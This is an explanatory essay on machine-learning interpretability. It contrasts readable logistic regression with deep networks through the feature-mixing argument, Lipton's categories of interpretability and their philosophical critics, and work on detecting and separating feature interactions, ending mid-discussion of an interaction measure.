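# Why deep neural networks resist interpretation: feature mixing and the critique of model intelligibility

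## How a neural network computes, and what it would mean to read one

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, into an output, such as a label or a probability. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic, and a network with several layers is called deep. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up every number in it, but researchers often describe deep networks as black boxes because a list of those numbers is not an explanation, in human terms, of why a given input led to a given output. Interpretability is the field that tries to provide such explanations.

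Since at least the 1990s, people have argued that deep networks are hard to interpret because each intermediate quantity combines everything beneath it, so no single number in the network has a meaning of its own. To judge that explanation, we need some idea of what it means for a number in a model to have a meaning. Logistic regression is the usual example of a model whose numbers do.

### Reading a logistic regression

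Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a list of features. A feature is a property that a model uses. Those that come from outside, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel, are its input features. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight, which is a number learned from data, and adds up the results together with a constant:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

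The left-hand side is the log odds. If the probability p is 0.8, the odds are 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Statisticians prefer this scale because a weighted sum can be any number, and so can log odds, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

On this scale, a weight can be read directly as the change in log odds when its feature increases by one unit and the other features stay the same. If w₁ is 0.7, increasing x₁ by one unit adds 0.7 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2. This factor is the same whatever the starting values of x₁ and the other features, but the resulting change in probability depends on those values. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to about 67%, but a probability of 1% only to about 2%.

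UCLA's teaching page *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* uses a sample of 200 students, 49 of them in an honors class. One fitted model has a weight of 0.123 for the mathematics score, 0.980 for being female and 0.059 for the reading score, with a constant of −11.77. Being female therefore multiplies the odds of being in the honors class by 2.66, and each extra point in mathematics multiplies them by 1.13. For a female student with 54 in mathematics and 52 in reading, the terms are 6.64, 0.98 and 3.07. With the constant, they sum to −1.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 25%. These four terms show how the model arrives at its prediction, but they don't establish what gets a student into an honors class.

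In *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of simple models, Räz (2024) points to several properties that make linear models easy to interpret. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and each weight is the strength with which one input counts. The contributions add up without affecting one another, and the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output, so a person who knows how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere. Logistic regression has these properties when its output is expressed in log-odds.

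A weight can no longer be read on its own once two features interact, that is, have a joint effect that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. UCLA shows this with a second model of the same students, which drops the reading score and adds a term for mathematics score times being female. The weight for being female is now −2.90, which describes the effect of being female at a mathematics score of zero, though nobody in the sample scored below 30. Read on its own, the weight would wrongly suggest that being female cuts the odds by about 95% at every score. At a score of 54, the same model gives female students about twice the odds of male students. The sample is too small to establish that the interaction is real, but even if it isn't, the weight for being female in this model makes sense only together with the weight for the added term.

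In the argument below, reading a model means giving each of its parts a meaning in terms of the input features, then combining those meanings into an account of the whole model. Each part's meaning must hold whatever the other parts are doing.

### From one layer to many

A weighted sum of the inputs can't represent some patterns. Suppose two input features are each 0 or 1, and the answer should be yes when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). To get all four cases right, a logistic regression would need negative log odds when both features are 0 and when both are 1. Those two log odds add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, so this sum would have to be negative. The model would also need positive log odds in the two mixed cases, but those add up to the same quantity, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right.

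A neural network gets around this by computing intermediate quantities, called hidden units or neurons. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(u) = max(u, 0). *Lecture IV* (Meila, 2026), from a machine-learning course, gives practical reasons for using functions of this shape. They are quick to compute, and they do not slow learning by flattening out for large inputs, as older S-shaped functions do.

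Two hidden units are enough to compute XOR, as lecture slides from Wellesley College show. The first unit computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A hidden unit's activation is the value it takes on a particular input. The activations change from row to row of the table, while the weights stay the same. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 when x₂ is 0 and decreases it by 1 when x₂ is 1, so no single number describes the effect of x₁ on the output.

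Hidden units that take their inputs from the same place form a layer, and a deep network stacks one layer on another. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, write the whole computation for a network with L hidden layers as follows:

h⁽⁰⁾ = x

h⁽ˡ⁾ = φ(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), for l = 1, 2, …, L

y = wʸ · h⁽ᴸ⁾ + bʸ

Here x is the list of input features and h⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations in layer l. W⁽ˡ⁾ is a table of weights with one row for each unit in layer l and one column for each unit in the layer below. The biases are b⁽ˡ⁾, and φ is the activation function, applied to each unit separately. The last line is an ordinary weighted sum of the top hidden layer's activations. A network in which numbers flow only from input to output, like this one, is called a feedforward network.

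Without the function φ, the extra layers would achieve nothing. Two layers of plain weighted sums give W⁽²⁾(W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾, which multiplies out to (W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾)x plus a constant, and a single layer can compute that same weighted sum.

When the task is a yes-or-no question, the output y can serve as the log odds. The last step of the network is then a logistic regression with the same form as the honors-class model. But each weight in the honors-class model multiplies something a person chose and named, such as a mathematics score. In the network, only the first hidden layer's weights multiply input features. The rest multiply activations, and whatever properties those activations track are the network's internal features, which nobody chose or named.

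Training does not assign names to a network's units. Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a measure of error at the output. A method called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. The person who builds the network chooses the number of units and their activation function, but what the units come to respond to is a by-product of getting the outputs right.

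Even a small neural network can have many parameters. For one demonstration in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues used a network with four input features and four hidden layers of 100 units each. It has 30,500 weights and 401 biases, whereas a logistic regression on the same features would have four weights and a constant.

Most large language models are transformers, which combine feedforward layers of this sort with an operation called attention that moves information between positions in a text. In the design described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention adds to each token's list a weighted sum of information from that token and the earlier ones, and a feedforward layer then processes each list separately. Both add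 their results to a running total, the residual stream, which passes through 12 to 96 or more blocks of this kind. The model computes the multipliers in the attention sum afresh for every text, so they are not weights in the sense used so far. The learned weights are in the tables the model uses to compute those multipliers.

### The popular contrast

The two kinds of model suggest a simple division between readable models and black boxes. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) told a conference audience that the most accurate learning methods are often the least intelligible. He counted neural networks as black boxes, along with random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. He warned that it can be dangerous to use such models in medicine when nobody understands them.

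The division is common well beyond the research literature. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton searched Google for "neural network black box" and got 2,410,000 results. "Logistic regression black box" got 600,000, and most of those pages mentioned logistic regression only as the interpretable alternative. Lipton reported these figures in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, published on KDnuggets, where he disputed the contrast, arguing that a linear model with very many features may be no easier to understand than a neural network. Some models don't fit neatly on either side, such as additive models, which learn a separate curve for each feature and add the curves up.

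### The argument from feature mixing

The size of a neural network only partly explains why it is hard to interpret, since a linear model can also be enormous, and calling the network a "black box" doesn't explain anything. The argument from feature mixing tries to give a deeper reason. Feature mixing means that a hidden unit depends on many input features at once, through the layers below it.

Craven set out most of the argument in 1996. He first pointed to size, since a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands of parameters, although each might be easy enough to understand alone. The second difficulty was that hidden units combine several features, so the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others and usually cannot be determined in isolation. The hidden units themselves are also hard to understand, because a property that means something to a person may be spread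 over many units, and each unit helps represent many properties.

Put in its strong form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. **Each hidden unit combines everything beneath it.** In the layer formula every unit receives a weighted sum of the whole layer below, and that layer received a weighted sum of the one below it, down to the input features. Tsang and colleagues, in their work on NIT, describe each hidden neuron as taking in all the nodes of the previous layer and creating a high-order interaction between them, meaning one that involves many quantities at once.

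2. **A weight therefore multiplies a quantity with no independent meaning, and has none itself.** A weight of 0.7 on age says something because "age" does. A weight of 0.7 on the 43rd unit of the third layer would say something only if one could state what that unit stands for, and according to the argument one cannot do so without bringing in everything that feeds it.

3. **No other part of the network serves as a unit of meaning.** Weights are not the only candidates. One might hope to find meaning in whole hidden units, in groups of them or in patterns of activation across a layer, and the conclusion follows only if all of these fail too.

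4. **So the network cannot be understood from its parts.** A person may know every weight and every activation and still have nothing from which to build up an account of the whole.

People who argue that mixing inputs removes meaning rarely state their assumption that a mixture of many inputs cannot represent anything a person would recognise. Their conclusion is also limited to understanding a network through its parts, and leaves open whether one could learn how the network behaves in another way, for instance by varying the inputs and watching the output.

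In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) reached much the same view as Craven had twenty-one years earlier, by considering where in the network a unit sits. One can understand what activates a unit in the first hidden layer, since its inputs are the input features, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the output. In the layers between, the causes and effects of a unit's activity are both much harder to express in meaningful terms, and each unit's effect depends on the activity of all the other units in its layer. They concluded that it "seems wise to abandon" the attempt to understand a network's decisions through its individual hidden units.

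Neither work goes quite as far as the strong form. Frosst and Hinton gave up on interpreting individual units, not every possible part. Craven allowed that meaningful features are often present in a network, encoded as patterns across many units. Both responded by leaving the network's insides alone and training a decision tree to imitate its outputs. A decision tree reaches its answer through a short series of tests that a person can follow. Frosst and Hinton's tree was less accurate than the network it imitated, classifying 96.76% of test images correctly on a standard collection of handwritten digits, compared with the network's 99.21%.

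## What "interpretable" can mean: Lipton's distinctions

The argument from feature mixing concludes that nobody can understand a deep network from its parts, but people mean several things by understanding a model. Zachary Lipton developed this criticism over three publications. His 2015 article on KDnuggets disputed the popular contrast between linear models and neural networks, but mostly did not address the definition of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished and named its meanings. The 2018 journal version, published under the same title, kept the definitions and conclusions and added some criticism of methods that explain a model after training.

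### Why people ask for interpretable models

Researchers usually score a trained model only by comparing its predictions with the right answers on examples kept out of training. Lipton reasoned that if people still want an interpretation of a model that scores well, the score must leave out something they care about. A hiring model, for instance, should be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but ethics is hard to write as a formula that training could optimise. Lipton found five aims behind the demand for interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness.

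Trusting a model may only mean being confident that it will predict well. In that case high enough accuracy should be sufficient, and interpretability adds nothing. Trust may instead depend on which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs only where people would too, handing decisions over to it should not lead to worse decisions on average, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs supervision. Trust can also concern harms that accuracy doesn't measure. A model that forecasts crime accurately could still keep sending police to neighbourhoods they already over-police.

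Others hope that a model will reveal causes. Training rewards a model for finding associations, causal or not, so the model can at best suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Opacity doesn't cause this problem. Lipton (2017) pointed out in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that linear models also fail to tell essential correlations from spurious ones. He thought critics often blamed neural networks for problems common to all supervised learning, in which models learn from examples labelled with the right answers.

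Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when circumstances change. Test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so test performance doesn't measure this ability. A model may learn that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. People may also change their behaviour in response to a model. The credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as one reason, yet borrowers can improve their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before.

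A linear model may transfer well for reasons unrelated to whether people can understand it. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*. In a simple case, two hospitals have similar patients, and the best prediction in each is a shared linear part plus a nonlinear part. The nonlinear part in the second hospital is *a* times as large as in the first. A flexible model that learned the first hospital's rule perfectly will be wrong in the second by (1 − *a*) times the original nonlinear part. A linear model, which omits the nonlinear part, will be wrong by *a* times the original. The linear model has the smaller squared error whenever *a* is below one half. It doesn't have this advantage if the relationship that changes between hospitals is itself linear.

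Informativeness matters when a model advises a person who makes the decision. Lipton gave the example of a doctoral student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. Naming one conference would answer the question but give the student little to reason with. A diagnostic model can help a doctor by showing similar past cases, even if its workings stay hidden. Fairness may require more. Courts use models to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and high accuracy doesn't rule out racial discrimination. Lipton argued that for people to contest such decisions, explanations must rest on claims that could be proved false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are.

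### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

These aims may call for different kinds of interpretability. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it after training. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training procedure.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In Lipton's more concrete version, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for a prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thought human capacity was so limited that people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude.

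*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive explanation. A step in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of an association. Because the inputs must make sense too, a model with anonymous or heavily processed features fails this test, even if its arithmetic is simple.

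*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training algorithm. For a linear model, researchers know how the error varies with the weights and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote that deep learning has no such guarantee. Its training methods work well in practice, but researchers could not explain why or be sure in advance that they would work on a new problem.

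A *post-hoc explanation* gives information about a trained model without necessarily describing how it works. It may be a written justification, a picture of what the network has learned, a list of similar cases, or a local explanation, which covers only inputs close to a particular one. For example, a saliency map highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton noted that people's accounts of their own decisions are post-hoc too, since the process that produces a decision may be separate from the one that explains it. Post-hoc explanations let people keep an accurate model, but he warned that a method designed to please its audience could produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

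### Applying the definitions to four models

The table applies these definitions to the first honors-class model, a linear model with a million features, a large decision tree and the two-unit XOR network.

| Model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? | What a post-hoc explanation could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little, since the terms already give a full account |
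| Linear, 1,000,000 features | No | Yes, if each feature has a meaning | Only with enough data or an added penalty | A summary, which may leave out most of the evidence |
| Decision tree, 20 levels | One prediction, but not the whole tree | Yes, test by test | Partly | A summary of the whole tree |
| XOR network, 2 hidden units | Yes | Yes, in this case | No | Little at this size |

A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than eleven days without a break to work through a single prediction of the million-feature model. A short summary would not help much if the evidence were spread widely. For example, if every feature contributed equally, an explanation naming ten of them would cover 0.001% of the total. Lipton raised this worry in 2015 about genomics, where datasets often have very many features.

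The proof that training has a unique solution also needs a condition that Lipton didn't mention. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other. Weights of 0.7 and 0 then give the same predictions as weights of 0 and 0.7, or 0.35 and 0.35, so all three pairs fit the data equally well. The same problem arises whenever a linear model has more features than training examples, as a million-feature model often does. Adding a penalty on the squares of the weights makes the solution unique again, but the weights then depend partly on the penalty.

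A decision tree with 20 full levels of yes-or-no tests has 2²⁰ endpoints, just over a million, yet each prediction takes only 20 tests. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the work needed to make a prediction. The usual training method repeatedly chooses the test that most reduces the error at that point. A person can follow this procedure, but it doesn't guarantee the best tree overall, and Räz notes that trees can be sensitive to small changes in the training data.

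The XOR network is easy to simulate, and its hidden units are easy to explain. The first counts how many of the two inputs are 1, and the second responds only when both are. Each unit combines both inputs, so mixing does not always destroy meaning. But this is a teaching example with two inputs and small round weights, and ordinary training does not push a larger network towards units like these. The network also fails the test Lipton used to illustrate algorithmic transparency, that training has a unique solution, because swapping the two hidden units along with their weights gives a different set of weights with exactly the same outputs.

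### Why linear models do not always win

Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. The claim that linear models are interpretable without qualification has nevertheless persisted. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) calls this claim incorrect and says that it often comes from treating interpretability as computational simplicity.

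1. "Interpretable" refers to several properties, so whether one model is more interpretable than another depends on which property is meant.
2. Simulatability depends on size, and a linear model with enough features is harder to work through than a compact network.
3. Decomposability requires meaningful inputs. To match the accuracy of networks, linear models often need features that engineers have processed heavily.
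4. Networks learn internal representations that researchers can visualise, put into words or use to find similar cases, which gives networks an advantage for some post-hoc explanations.
5. Linear models do have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but it is only one of the properties in question.

Lipton concluded more generally that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term and show that the model meets that definition. He also granted that linear models seem to have a better record in studying the natural world, though he knew of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

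The second premise is weaker when both models take the same inputs. A single hidden unit connected to every input has as many weights as a linear model, and most networks have many more units. A network can be easier to simulate only if the linear model uses more features than the network does. Lipton's case therefore depends heavily on the third premise, about how engineers prepare those features.

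Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, such as pixels. Linear models often use features that people have constructed, for example by rescaling word counts by each word's rarity or compressing many measurements into a few. In the 2015 article, Lipton asked whether the real choice might be between simple models with uninterpretable features and uninterpretable models with simple features. In the 2016 paper, he added evidence from a medical-records study published that year. He and two colleagues had found that linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, only by giving up decomposability.

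One study cannot show how common this trade-off is, and linear models are not the only simple alternative. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) also counts additive models and carefully optimised decision trees as simple. A linear model must raise or lower a risk score steadily with age, whereas an additive model can let the risk of reoffending fall and then level off. Which models count as simple affects how much accuracy people should expect to lose by using one. Lipton warned that insisting on transparency might rule out any model able to match people on complex tasks, and that a transparent model that wins doctors' trust today could hold back better health care later. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes the opposite side and recommends interpretable models for such decisions.

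Even where the trade-off is real, raw inputs don't make a network decomposable. Lipton's definition also requires an intuitive explanation for every parameter and calculation. In 2015 he conceded that individual parameters in deep networks don't have simple explanations, and added that networks might therefore be harder to understand than linear models when there are few features. The feature-mixing argument concerns these parameters and calculations, so this part of Lipton's criticism doesn't refute it.

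### A weight that changes sign

Lipton also argued that the weights of a linear model can be less informative than they look. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model's other features include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The invented figures below show how the sign could change if older people are both more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to catch flu.

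| Group | Flu cases among vaccinated people | Flu cases among unvaccinated people |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 of 900 | 20 of 100 |
| Younger | 1 of 100 | 18 of 900 |
| Everyone | 101 of 1,000 | 38 of 1,000 |

A logistic regression that uses only vaccination gives it a weight of about +1.05, which multiplies the odds of flu by 2.8. If the model also includes age group, the weight becomes about −0.7, which halves the odds. Lipton described a similar effect in a diabetes model. If the features include blood glucose, a much better predictor than sugar intake, training will shift weight to it and away from sugar intake, which might otherwise be expected to get a positive weight.

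Räz replies that this is a problem with using a model to understand the world, whereas by interpretability he means understanding the model itself. The reply works for the flu example. Each weight correctly describes how its own model's predictions change, though neither alone establishes what vaccination does. The changing sign matters for finding causes or informing a doctor, but it doesn't make the model's calculation harder to read, so it doesn't weaken the contrast between linear models and networks in the argument from feature mixing.

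Räz gives the same answer about engineered features, where it is less convincing. If a weight of 0.7 multiplies an unnamed combination of 200 measurements, a reader can't even tell what the model responds to. When the combination is a weighted sum, the reader can multiply it out to get a weight for each original measurement, but this doesn't work if it involves thresholds or ratios. As Lin and colleagues point out, a model is linear only relative to a chosen set of features. If engineers have combined measurements into complicated features, a linear model that uses them can therefore have the same feature-mixing problem that networks are said to have.

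### Understanding the whole model

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that Lipton's definition of simulatability is too easy to satisfy, because following one input through to its output doesn't make the whole system transparent. A complicated program might immediately return an error message for some input, and that path would be easy to follow even if the rest of the program were obscure. Lipton may have meant that a person should be able to follow every path, but the possible inputs are endless. Predicting how a system will behave in general requires knowing how its parts work together.

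Creel proposes three other kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules the whole system follows to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. A system can have one of these without the others. In a small image-recognition network, a person could trace each unit's response to a new picture and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Creel concludes that such a network lacks functional transparency.

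Nobody could work through the million-feature linear model by hand, but a single weight gives the change in the log odds when one feature rises by a unit, whatever the values of the other features. The XOR network takes seconds to work through, yet no single number gives the effect of either input. Linear models therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on size and that simulatability doesn't measure. Räz treats this kind of interpretability as a matter of degree. He agrees with Lipton that it declines as a model gains inputs, but points out that this is also true of other kinds of model.

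Räz's analysis supports Lipton on another point. Even when interpretability means only understanding how outputs depend on inputs, Räz finds no single mathematical property that explains why both linear models and decision trees are interpretable. People understand a linear model from the bottom up, because they can infer its behaviour everywhere from its behaviour in one place. They understand a decision tree from the top down, by seeing how it divides up all the possible inputs, and they can't infer its behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. The two families share only constant functions, which give the same output for every input.

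*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) suggests sorting kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning is explained and which part is used to explain it. Under this scheme, explaining a prediction by the model's weights would differ from explaining it by the training data, a distinction Lipton's categories don't draw directly.

### Whether the word is needed

Lipton asked researchers to define interpretability before claiming it. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that they need the concept so often. She argues that it has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. People may be able to pursue those goals directly. For instance, to check a lending model for discrimination, an auditor could submit pairs of applications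 that differ only in the applicant's race and compare the results, without looking inside the model. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* likewise treats opacity in medical models as a problem to the extent that it might stop a model from generalising or stop doctors from making good decisions with it.

Lipton's definitions partly answer the complaint about vagueness, since one can check whether a person can work through a model in a given time. Decomposability is harder to define precisely because, as Creel notes, Lipton didn't specify what kind of explanation would be good enough for each part. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sees a similar problem with explanation methods generally, which have no well-defined goal until someone says what it means to understand a model.

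Some goals seem to need more than a comparison of outputs. Creel describes how Google researchers repeatedly altered random images to find out which features an image classifier associated with dumbbells. The resulting pictures included parts of arms, perhaps because the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel thinks the engineers would probably not have discovered this from the network's correct answers alone. They could have tested it on pictures of dumbbells without arms, but only if they had already suspected the problem. But they did not need to give each weight a meaning to find it, so the example supports Krishnan's advice to start from the goal.

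Researchers still use Lipton's categories, though not always with his meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and gave each method one main category. It classed decision trees as simulatable and linear and additive models as decomposable. It limited ordinary trees to at most six levels. It put k-nearest neighbours, which bases each prediction on the most similar stored examples, under algorithmic transparency. But it defines that term as the openness of the calculation from input to output, whereas Lipton used it for what one can prove about training. By the paper's definition, a deep network might also qualify, since anyone with a copy can inspect every step of its arithmetic.

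## Feature mixing: how hidden units come to depend on every input

The first premise of the argument from feature mixing is that each hidden unit combines everything beneath it. In the feedforward networks described so far, this is true by design unless some weights are exactly zero. But we can't tell from the connections alone how strongly a unit depends on each input, or how the mixing affects the output. Even when a hidden unit combines two features, a person could describe their effects on the output one at a time, unless the features interact.

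### When features interact

In their work on detecting interactions, Tsang and colleagues use a formal definition that covers any number of features. Take a function f and a set I of its input features, and try to write f as a sum with one term for each feature in I, where the term for feature i makes no use of xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(all features except xᵢ), summed over i in I

If no choice of terms makes this equation true, the features in I interact.

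For a pair, the definition requires f to be the sum of one term that ignores x₁ and another that ignores x₂. The function x₁ + x₂² splits this way, but x₁x₂ does not. If f splits, then f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) must be 0, because each value of each term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For x₁x₂ the total is 1, and for XOR it is −2.

Larger sets of features can interact in the same way. The function x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) contains an interaction between x₁ and x₂ and another among x₂, x₃ and x₄. Three features can interact as a set only if every pair of them interacts, but pairwise interactions don't guarantee a three-way interaction. In x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, every pair interacts, but there is no three-way interaction because each term leaves out one feature.

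Tsang and colleagues prove that if a set of features interacts in a network's output, at least one hidden unit must receive all of them, directly or through lower layers. If no unit in the top hidden layer did, each unit there would be missing at least one feature in the set. The units missing the first feature could then form one group, the remaining units missing the second could form another, and so on. The output is a weighted sum of these units, so it would be a sum of group totals, each of which leaves out one feature. By definition, the features would then not interact.

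Some mixing is therefore unavoidable in any feedforward network that computes a function like XOR. Ordinary networks mix features far more than such interactions require. Almost all their weights are nonzero, so every hidden unit receives every feature, and the proposition can't rule out any interaction.

### Counting the routes

In the network with four input features and four hidden layers of 100 units, a route from an input feature to the output passes through one unit in each hidden layer. Each feature therefore has 100⁴, or 100 million, routes to the output. It reaches each unit in the second hidden layer by 100 routes, each in the third by 10,000 and each in the fourth by a million.

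In a ReLU network, a route is open only when every unit along it has a positive activation. Multiplying the five weights along each open route from x₁ and adding the products gives the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in x₁. Changing x₃ can switch a hidden unit on or off. Each unit lies on a million of the routes from x₁, so one switch can open or close up to a million routes. The effect of x₁ therefore depends on x₃, even though the weights stay the same.

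Three hidden units are enough to show this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄)

u = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

With x₂ and x₄ fixed at 0, the activations are as follows.

| x₁ | x₃ | h₁ | h₂ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 leaves u unchanged when x₃ is 0 and raises it by 1 when x₃ is 1. Neither first-layer unit receives both x₁ and x₃, so the two features first interact in the second layer. The unit u depends on all four inputs but is still easy to describe. When every input is 0 or 1, u is the number of ones minus one, or zero if there are no ones. A second-layer unit in the larger network combines 100 units with unequal weights and may have no description this simple.

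### How much mixing training produces

A network that needs only a few interactions between features could compute them in separate hidden units. Tsang and colleagues tested whether training produces this separation in their study of Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT). They generated 30,000 examples from y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with each feature drawn at random between −1 and 1, and divided them equally between training, tuning and testing. A network must combine x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ to compute this function, but no hidden unit needs to depend on all four features.

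They ran ten trials with the network of four 100-unit layers, using different penalties on large weights to encourage simpler solutions. They counted the units that mixed the two pairs, which they called entangling. A unit counted if paths of nonzero weights led from all four features to the unit and from the unit to the output. Because trained weights are rarely exactly zero, they set all weights below a cutoff to zero and repeated the count at many cutoffs. They ignored units that had captured neither pair.

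With the penalties, only a fairly small share of the first-layer units mixed the pairs, but nearly all the relevant second-layer units did, whatever the cutoff. So the first premise also holds here after training, even though the problem splits in two and the penalties favor small weights.

This count measures connections, however, and the two pairs had almost no joint effect on the output. The NIT model described below had a typical error of 0.0013 on this task, and the ordinary networks did about as well, so their outputs must have been very close to x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, in which the pairs contribute separately. With errors of that size, a four-point calculation that swaps a whole pair would typically give no more than about 0.005, for a target that ranges from −2 to 2. The second layer mixed the pairs, and the layers above it almost completely cancelled the effect of that mixing on the output.

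### Keeping interactions apart

NIT changes the network so that mixing can't spread. Above the first hidden layer, the network divides into 20 blocks with no connections between them, and the output is the sum of one contribution from each block. Every block has an adjustable switch for each input feature. During the first phase of training, a penalty applies if any block uses more than K features, where K is a limit the researchers choose. A second penalty lowers the average number of features per block and shuts down unneeded blocks. Training then fixes the switches and continues without the penalties. On the two-product problem, NIT kept the pairs apart at every cutoff.

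The finished model is a kind of additive model in which each term can use up to K features. Tsang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary network on four real datasets. In the table, error is the root-mean-square error in standard deviations of the outcome, so lower is better. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.

| Task | Additive model without interactions | NIT, lowest limit tried | NIT, highest limit tried | Ordinary network |
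|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.506 | 0.448 (K = 2) | 0.43 (K = 4) | 0.445 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 0.55 | 0.31 (K = 2) | 0.240 (K = 4) | 0.22 |
| Return to intensive care within 30 days (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.76 (K = 2) | 0.77 (K = 6) | 0.771 |
| Photographs of cats and deer (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.849 (K = 10) | 0.860 (K = 20) | 0.860 |

For house prices, NIT matched the ordinary network using only interactions between pairs of features. For bicycle rentals, its error was about 9% higher than the network's even when it could combine four features. The intensive-care task hardly needed interactions. On the photographs, NIT matched the network although its 20 blocks could use at most 400 of the 3,072 pixel values in total. But nobody can visualize a joint function of 20 pixel values, so a model can be unreadable even if it keeps its interactions separate.

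These results show that the four tasks require much less mixing than an ordinary network contains. However, NIT trains a new network rather than unmixing an existing one. Its training doesn't guarantee that the blocks will find the true interactions, and finding the best K may take many attempts.

### Mixing without interaction

The networks in the two-product experiment cancelled their mixing approximately. A simpler example cancels it exactly:

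ReLU(x₁ + x₃) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₃) = x₁ + x₃

If x₁ + x₃ is positive, the first unit passes it on and the second gives zero. If it is −3, the first unit gives zero and the second gives 3, which the output subtracts to get −3. x₁ and x₃ interact in each hidden unit, yet the output is just their sum. Tsang and colleagues gave this kind of example to show that inputs can share a hidden unit without interacting in the output. They thought trained weights were very unlikely to match exactly enough for this to happen. But interactions can nearly cancel without an exact match, and an interaction too small to affect any prediction hardly matters to someone trying to understand the output.

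Measuring interaction in a network therefore requires a test of its outputs. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, extends the four-point calculation to any number of features. Take two inputs, x and z, such as the records of two neighbourhoods, and swap the value of one feature i between them:

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with zᵢ) − f(z with xᵢ) + f(z)

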